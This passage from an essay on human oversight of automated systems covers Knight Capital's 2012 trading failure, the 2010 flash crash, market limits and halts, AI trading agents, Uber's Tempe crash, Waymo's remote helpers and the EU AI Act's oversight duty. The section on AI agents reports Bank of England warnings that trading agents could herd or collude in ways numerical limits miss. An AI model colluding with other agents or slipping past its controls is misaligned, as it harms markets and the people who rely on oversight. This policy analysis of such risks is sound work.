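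In the last days of July 2012, a Knight technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Power Peg originally stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that made this possible to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again.

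From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending child orders without stopping. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

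Senior staff saw a large position building soon after the market opened but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their main risk display gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits that applied, and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. By the time they stopped the router, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and it lost more than $460 million as a result.

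$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute, or about $170,000 per second

This is an average, since the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed out the positions. Approving the trades individually would have been impractical because, at five seconds each, 4 million approvals would take one person almost three years of full-time work.

People had time to prevent the failure, however. The first e-mail arrived 89 minutes before the market opened, and the SEC concluded that Knight could have averted the failure by acting on the e-mails or having a second technician check the installation. After the opening, staff could still have disconnected the router, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to do so.

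An automatic limit would have been much faster. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The router built positions worth $6.65 billion in total, or about $2.5 million per second on average. At that rate, a working limit would have stopped the router in roughly a second. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

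### The flash crash and a five-second pause

Knight's failure began with one faulty program, but on 6 May 2010 programs that were mostly working as intended had together caused a market crash. The Dow Jones share index fell about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of the loss within the next twenty.

Prices were already falling on bad economic news from Europe when an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth more than $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, its program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time:

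contracts sold this minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

The rule treats heavy trading as a sign of plenty of buyers. But high-speed programs were buying contracts and quickly passing them on to one another, which raised volume without adding buyers who would keep the contracts. If such trading lifts volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, for example, the selling program raises its sales from 900 a minute to 2,700, even though no new buyers have appeared.

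At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. The joint staff report that the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, published that September treats the pause as the turning point for the futures. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and some sold for a cent. This was partly because firms' own safety systems had paused their trading, which protected each firm but left few buyers and made the market less stable.

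Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". In an earlier statement on the preliminary findings, he had called for brief halts as "deep breath mechanisms" that would give markets time to restore order.

### Limits in place of approval

Regulators responded to such failures mainly with controls set in advance. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which makes brokers responsible for limiting the risk from every order sent through them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016) set out detailed duties for trading firms. US exchanges added price bands for individual shares and tightened the rules for halting the whole market, which the flash crash had not triggered.

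| Control | Who sets it | What triggers it | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and sign-off (EU) | The trading firm | A new or substantially changed algorithm | Whether it may start trading |
| Pre-trade limits (US and EU) | The broker or trading firm | An order, or a running total, that exceeds a limit on price, size or exposure | Where the limits lie and, in the EU, whether to release a blocked order as an exception |
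| Execution throttle (EU) | The trading firm | A set number of repeated executions | Whether to switch the system back on |
| Kill function (EU) | The trading firm | An emergency, such as an algorithm behaving unexpectedly | When to cancel orders, and which ones |
| Price bands on a share (US) | The exchanges, under a plan approved by the SEC | A price stuck for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average | Whether to trade again after a pause of about five minutes |
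| Market-wide halt (US) | The exchanges, under rules approved by the SEC | A fall in the S&P 500 of 7, 13 or 20 per cent from the previous close | Whether to return after 15 minutes or, after a 20 per cent fall, the next day |

In the EU, a person chosen by senior management must authorise each new or substantially changed algorithm. The firm tests the algorithm away from the live market. Before releasing it, the firm limits how many financial products it can trade, how many venues it can trade on, and how large its orders and positions can be. At least once a year, the firm must also check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

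Once the market opens, an order that breaks a pre-trade limit does not reach the exchange. Staff can release it only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk department checks it and a designated person authorises it. People therefore approve a few exceptions instead of millions of ordinary orders. ESMA expects firms to prevent traders from overriding these "hard blocks" on their own or evading them by splitting a blocked order. It also expects firms to compare the total of the child orders with the parent order, which would have caught Knight's fault.

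The kill function lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It cannot reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have held the shares it had already bought. EU firms must also have alerts that sound within five seconds of unexpected trading. At Knight's average rate of loss, those five seconds would have cost about $850,000 before anyone had read the alert. That is far less than Knight actually lost, but it shows why an alert is a poor substitute for a limit that acts automatically.

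A firm cannot avoid these duties by having a trader approve its orders. ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a computer has determined, for example, the price, timing or quantity, because those choices can be wrong even when a person has authorised the order.

### Evidence on limits and halts

Rule 15c3-5 had applied for more than a year when Knight failed. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive had signed the required annual certificate, but because of a drafting error it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The case shows that the requirement did not ensure a working limit, but it is little evidence against such limits themselves.

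In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the bank in 2024, automatic hard limits blocked $255 billion of it. A pop-up warning relied on the trader's attention, but the trader could dismiss it without reading it all, and it stopped none of the remaining $189 billion. That amount went to an algorithm that was to sell the shares in portions throughout the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices fell sharply, especially in the Nordic countries.

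After that crash, ESMA and national regulators reviewed pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. They found that most firms had them, but practices differed and were "not always robust". There is no good public count of the errors that limits have prevented, because blocked orders never reach the market. ESMA now expects firms to record how often their limits are triggered, which should at least help them find limits that are too loose.

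Market-wide halts are easier to study, and the findings are mixed. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam used a mathematical model to show how a halt can cause the price swings it is meant to prevent. Traders who expect the market to close soon sell early to avoid being trapped, which pushes the price towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the same model, if only the main market closes, traders can move to a smaller one and make prices there more volatile.

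China's experience in January 2016 fits the first prediction. New rules there halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days. On the second occasion, it reached the 7 per cent limit within minutes of reopening. Regulators then suspended the rules. The limits were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still wanting to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. China's experience alone does not show how much this incentive added to the fall, because bad news was already driving prices down.

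The American halts have worked better. They stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the market did not go on to reach the 13 per cent limit on any of those days. An industry working group concluded that the halts had helped to calm the market and found no significant magnet effect. The group included the exchanges that run the halts, so it was partly judging its own work. Still, the wider gap between the American limits gives traders less reason to rush to sell before the next halt.

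Halts in individual shares can also spread stress. On 24 August 2015, US price bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders could not value a fund reliably while some of the shares it held were not trading, so they were less willing to buy the fund when its price fell. The exchanges later changed how trading restarts after such pauses.

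### Why limits suit markets

Markets are unusually well suited to this form of control because the dangerous quantities are easy to measure. Before sending an order, a computer can check its price, size and effect on the firm's total exposure against fixed limits. A Patriot battery has no comparable number that separates a friendly aircraft from a missile. A limit also works even if nobody understands why the algorithm placed an order, so complexity is less of an obstacle than elsewhere.

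Stopping is also relatively safe, because a firm that stops trading usually loses only money, whereas a crew that holds fire may be killed by a real missile. An exchange can halt all its trading at once, and common rules extend a halt to other exchanges. Exchanges can also cancel some trades afterwards, as they did with thousands made at absurd prices in the flash crash. This remedy is limited because the other parties may already have acted on those trades. After Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

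Competition would weaken these limits if they were optional. Checking an order takes a little time, and before Rule 15c3-5 some brokers offered fast-trading customers "naked access", a connection to the exchange without the broker's own checks. Brokers that did check orders risked losing those customers. The rule requires every broker to apply the checks, so a broker can no longer win business by leaving them out. The EU similarly requires clients' orders to pass through limits that only the firm providing the connection can change. Firms still compete to make their checks faster, but this does much less harm than competing to remove them. The arrangement depends on a regulator that can inspect and punish all the competitors, which two armies at war do not have.

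### AI agents

Until recently, most trading algorithms followed rules that people had written. Regulators are now preparing for AI agents that devise and carry out strategies themselves. Few firms seem to use such agents yet. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, *Agents of change*, 2026). In November, human traders still thought agentic trading was a long way off (St. Clair, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, 2026), though they have an obvious interest in that being true. But FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has found that its members are beginning to explore several kinds of agent, including some that execute trades (Ruppert, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*).

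FINRA lists agents acting without human validation among the risks, but Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic". She suggested that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

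Existing limits apply to AI, because a cap on order size blocks an oversized order whether a person or a neural network produced it. Some firms already use AI to generate trading signals that conventional algorithms act on, often with no human involved, and ESMA expects them to allow for this when they set their limits. Testing before release is harder to apply to AI, because a system that keeps adjusting itself may change substantially through many small steps, none of which triggers a new test.

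The greater concern is that many agents might each stay within their limits and still cause a crash together, much as programs did in 2010. If they respond to the same news in the same way, they may all sell at once. The Bank of England is running simulations to find out which design features encourage this herding. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Thirteen months later, he warned that trading agents could also collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Collusion would be especially hard to catch with numerical limits, since each order might look normal.

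Breeden has raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of the Bank's advisory group on AI had already discussed two difficulties in February. Agents may act too fast for existing kill switches and circuit breakers, and a kill switch might shut down functions that other people depend on. Speed is mainly a problem when a person has to press the switch, since the Chicago exchange's computers paused trading automatically in 2010. The second difficulty is more serious because the Bank expects agents to make payments as well as trades, and a halt in payments could leave people unable to buy food.

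## Driverless cars: from the watching driver to the remote helper

An automatic stop is less useful on the road than in a market, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a crash or block an ambulance. Companies have instead kept people available to help. Some put a driver behind the wheel to watch the system and take over when it fails. Others send out cars with no driver and employ remote staff to give guidance when a car signals for it.

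SAE International, an engineering body, grades automated driving from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and catch the system's mistakes. At Level 3, the system monitors the road, so the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car drives itself within a limited area or set of conditions and must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong.

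### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber meant the system to drive its test route by itself, but an operator behind the wheel had to watch it as a Level 2 driver would. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

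| Seconds before impact | The system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at 44 mph | Looked down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane | Looking down |
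| 1.5 | Found an unknown object partly in its path and planned to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Took the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

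The sensors had detected the woman in good time, but the software discarded an object's past movements whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object. Uber's engineers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The system gave the operator no warning during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. If it could not, Uber relied on the operator to make the impact less severe.

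Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but it suggests that the car's standard automatic braking would have helped more than the human driver did.

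An attentive operator could probably have prevented the death too, according to the NTSB. A rough calculation supports this. The car was 243 feet (74 metres) away 3.9 seconds before impact. If a driver had begun to react then and taken 1.5 seconds to brake, the car would have travelled 30 metres before braking and another 22 while braking, stopping 22 metres short of the point of impact. An operator who waited for the system's alert would have had less than four metres in which to react and stop.

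### Blaming the nearest human

The operator's phone was streaming a television programme. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down at the console, and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing little to keep operators attentive. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked the video it recorded of operators.

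The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem for industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever they cannot automate, including noticing when the machine is wrong. Even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Skills also fade without practice, yet an operator taking over in an emergency needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

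The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, so she had reason to expect another uneventful trip. But monotony does not explain everything she did, because the camera footage shows her looking repeatedly at something in the console before the car had left Uber's premises.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that human operators often take the blame for such accidents, even when they had little control. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By absorbing the blame, the operator can protect the technology and the company behind it.

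The legal outcome in Tempe resembles this pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. A year later they charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) argues that drivers are less blameworthy if they never had a fair chance to do what the role demanded, and that inattention is almost unavoidable when a task demands too little. This supports judging the operator less harshly, though it hardly acquits her, since Uber's rules required her to watch the road and she could have put the phone away. It also supports judging Uber much more harshly, since the company could have predicted that some operators would stop watching.

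### How long a driver needs

A driver in a Level 2 car has to notice danger unaided. At Level 3 the car alerts the driver to take over, so engineers need to know how much warning to give. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers took to respond. They asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control of a car travelling at 70 mph on a motorway, in non-emergency conditions. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds when only monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds when reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

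At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. A warning timed for the median driver would therefore give the slowest drivers far too little time. People respond faster when the situation is urgent. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds, with the means of individual experiments ranging from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers holding a phone or another device were slower.

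Drivers also need time to regain full control after taking the wheel. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), their steering took 35 to 40 seconds to become stable. Most of this research took place in simulators, where participants know they are in an experiment and cannot get hurt, so ordinary drivers on a long commute may do worse.

Recent investigations suggest that some drivers fail to step in when partial automation misses a hazard. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) examined two night-time crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at 75 mph hit a car that had stopped on the motorway and killed its driver. In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone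 hit two stopped cars and killed both drivers. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered away, although in each case the car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the obstacle.

Ford uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the road. But a brief glance ahead reset the timer for the distraction alert, so a driver could spend most of a trip looking elsewhere without triggering it. The San Antonio driver repeatedly looked away, mainly at the car's touchscreen. The system also could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB found that driver monitoring urgently needs standard performance requirements. Better monitoring might not have prevented the Philadelphia crash, because drink or drugs had impaired the Ford's driver.

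Courts have begun to divide the blame between drivers and manufacturers. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided a case over a 2019 crash in which a Tesla with its Autopilot system engaged killed a woman standing beside a parked car. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. The jury held him 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. One verdict does not settle the law, but it gives manufacturers a financial reason to stop relying on drivers they know may not be watching.

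### The remote helper

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, removed the driver. Its cars operate at Level 4 and contact a remote helper when they are unsure what to do. Helpers can see the car's camera images and a three-dimensional picture of what its sensors have detected. They answer questions but do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. The car can reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

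In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The 70 include a response team in the United States that deals with crashes and emergency services. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only this team could move a stopped car.

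Other companies draw the line between advising and driving differently. Tesla's helpers can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a comparison of seven companies published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey in March 2026. Helpers at the shuttle company May Mobility can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle is not normally permitted to make. Interiano told the senator in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe even if no helper answers, for example by pulling off the motorway.

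This arrangement avoids some of Bainbridge's ironies, because nobody has to stare at an uneventful road and the car should be able to wait safely for an answer. The signal delay, which Waymo says is typically 150 milliseconds one way to its American centres and 250 to those abroad, would matter a great deal to someone steering remotely, but it matters much less to someone telling a stationary car which lane is closed.

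A helper can still give the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a helper a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The helper replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still extended, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

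A person who had less information than the machine overruled its correct response, as happened over Überlingen. Markey's office suggested that a slow connection or a helper without a US driving licence might have contributed. The licence explanation seems unlikely, because the helper was in Michigan and Waymo's helpers must hold a local licence. The incident still undermines the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice.

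### When every car asks at once

One helper can serve 43 cars only if few of them need help at the same time. The helpers can keep up as long as

requests per hour × minutes per request < helpers on duty × 60

Seventy helpers have at most 4,200 minutes in an hour. None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its cars request help, so the rates here are only illustrative. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one request every two hours and each request takes one minute to answer. Answering them all would take 1,500 minutes an hour, a little over a third of the helpers' time. Some cars would still wait briefly, because requests bunch together by chance.

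If all 3,000 cars request help at once, the helpers answer 70 in the first minute, and the last car waits 3,000 ÷ 70, or about 43 minutes. If each car sends a new request every ten minutes, 18,000 requests arrive each hour but the helpers can answer only 4,200, so the queue keeps growing. Doubling the staff would halve the 43-minute wait, but answering every request within a minute would take 3,000 helpers, one for each car. The saving over human drivers depends on the cars not having the same problem at the same time.

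On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote helper to confirm that it was safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion.

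The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted more than 1,500 robotaxi stalls at junctions or in traffic lanes, though some cars may have stalled more than once. It reported that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded, and the city once waited almost an hour for a response.

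Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that stalled robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Helpers may then need to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they deal with each car separately. The capacity condition leaves this out, so it underestimates how hard a backlog is to clear.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the outage an "operational management failure". That seems right, since each car was following a cautious rule that had worked in smaller outages. Waymo introduced the confirmations when its fleet was small and did not adapt them as the fleet grew. Mary Cummings, who proposed certifying autonomous weapons, said the outage showed that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's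 *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars ask humans for help less often. It gave the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is staged oversight, although Waymo loosened supervision only after it had failed. The change reduces requests during a power cut but does nothing for other events that affect many cars at once. Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock again during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get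 stuck*, 2026).

People can still control the cars by pausing the whole service, which does not require them to understand each car's problem. This works best early, because a stuck car cannot drive back to its depot.

### Are the cars safer without a driver?

Waymo's record on crashes, which are a separate matter from traffic jams, looks good. Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no one behind the wheel up to January 2025, and compared their crashes with estimates for human drivers on similar streets. Waymo's cars were in two crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 13. That is roughly 0.04 per million miles against 0.23, a reduction of 85 per cent. Because the numbers are small, the true reduction could be anywhere between 39 and 99 per cent.

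The researchers work for Waymo, and the human crash rate is an estimate that depends on how many crashes go unreported. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The study covers ordinary streets but not motorways. In November 2026, after the study, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's motorways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" after they repeatedly drove into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

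Crash rates also omit some kinds of harm, such as blocking an ambulance, even if the patient dies. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

Much less is known about deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do better, a fleet would have to drive about

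3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death, and further if any occurred. That once seemed out of reach, but Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week by February 2026 and would cover the distance in about 16 months at that rate.

Even with these reservations, the results count against the assumption that a car is safer with a person ready to intervene. A remote helper could do nothing about most of the crashes in the study, because crashes happen in seconds. If the cars did better than human drivers, it was because of their design, their testing and the limits on where they drove.

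### Two legal answers

American and British lawmakers have both accepted that a car may have no human driver, but they differ on who is then responsible for it.

In 2018 the US Department of Transportation issued guidance under which federal vehicle rules would "no longer assume" that a driver is human. Firlej and Taeihagh contrast this with the Pentagon's directive, which kept human judgment as an explicit aim. The guidance relied on voluntary standards and left most other rules to the states, some of which still required a human driver. Arizona did not examine companies' safety plans before they tested on its roads, and the NTSB found that the state's weak oversight contributed to the Tempe crash. The NTSB recommended requiring companies to submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary.

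Federal regulators have since filled some of the gaps. From 2021 they required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and in 2022 they adapted crash-protection rules to cars with no steering wheel. But when Markey's office finished its inquiry in March 2026, no federal standard covered the qualifications, response times or location of remote helpers. Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate. In July a federal lawmaker proposed standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

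States can act faster, as California did with its motorway ban. But they mostly act after something has gone wrong, and a company may face different rules in different states.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibilities in advance. It treats a car as driving autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A company therefore cannot get approval for a self-driving car that needs a watching driver to be safe.

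- The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the car drives. Ministers must set safety principles aimed at a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Hiding or falsifying safety information is a crime, for which senior managers can be personally liable.
- A licensed operator is responsible for journeys on which nobody in the car has to be ready to drive. It has to detect problems and respond to them, which would include employing enough remote helpers.
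- The user-in-charge is a person in the car who can take over. Prosecutors cannot hold this person liable for how the car drives itself, but the user remains responsible for matters such as insurance and roadworthiness.

The regulator can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and independent inspectors investigate incidents to learn from them instead of assigning blame. Under an earlier law, insurers must compensate victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

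This is an example of collaborative governance. It makes a moral crumple zone less likely, because the law already specifies which company is responsible for the driving. It also helps satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, since each duty belongs to someone who can reasonably be expected to understand it. In a power cut like San Francisco's, a British regulator could ask the licensed operator to show that it had planned for thousands of simultaneous requests, and could restrict its licence if it had not.

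The Act has not yet been shown to work. Much of its detail depends on later regulations, including what operators must do to get a licence, and the government did not plan to have the full system working until the second half of 2027. The division of duties may also be unclear in practice, for instance if a developer's software and an operator's slow response both contribute to a crash.

Having a user-in-charge brings back the problem of taking over. When the car signals this person to drive, it must allow enough time, keep driving safely in the meantime and handle a failure to respond. Once that time runs out, the user becomes legally responsible for the driving again. If regulators base the period on the median takeover time in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, many people will become legally responsible before they have regained control.

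## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the systems it classes as high-risk while they are in use, whereas British law will not accept a self-driving car that needs someone watching it to be safe. The high-risk class includes AI that companies and governments use to identify faces, choose job applicants, grade exams, score borrowers or decide who gets public benefits, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

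Most of these systems make recommendations about people, and an official or manager has minutes or days to respond. Volume is therefore a bigger problem than speed. The overseer has to keep looking for a few mistakes among many similar recommendations.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the full text of the duty of oversight, which has five paragraphs.

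Under paragraph 1, the provider must design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee it during use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. This covers in particular the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Legislators thus expect overseers to catch the errors that good data and testing have missed, which are likely to be the hardest to spot.

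Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a screen that shows the evidence before the recommendation. The provider can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a senior officer check every refusal.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

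- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

The list covers much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access, but it omits the time staff need to review each case. A provider could satisfy every item and still sell the system to an office that gives its staff ten seconds per case.

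The item on automation bias requires little, because people can know about the bias and still show it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55 per cent of the time, even with the information they needed to catch the system's mistake in front of them. The article also repeats Bainbridge's warning about the loss of skills, which a legal power to intervene does not prevent.

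Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which matches people's faces or other features against a database from a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five, two reviewers who judge independently would both confirm 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of false matches. If the second reviewer simply trusts the first, the figure is still 20 per cent. The Patriot crews made roughly this error when they took one another's mistake as confirmation.

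EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to someone being detained.

### Deployers and the new dates

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must follow the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. Police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match from a search of recorded footage.

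The "necessary support" arguably includes enough time for each case, but the Act sets no minimum time and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, benefits and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The amendment also softened a related duty, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

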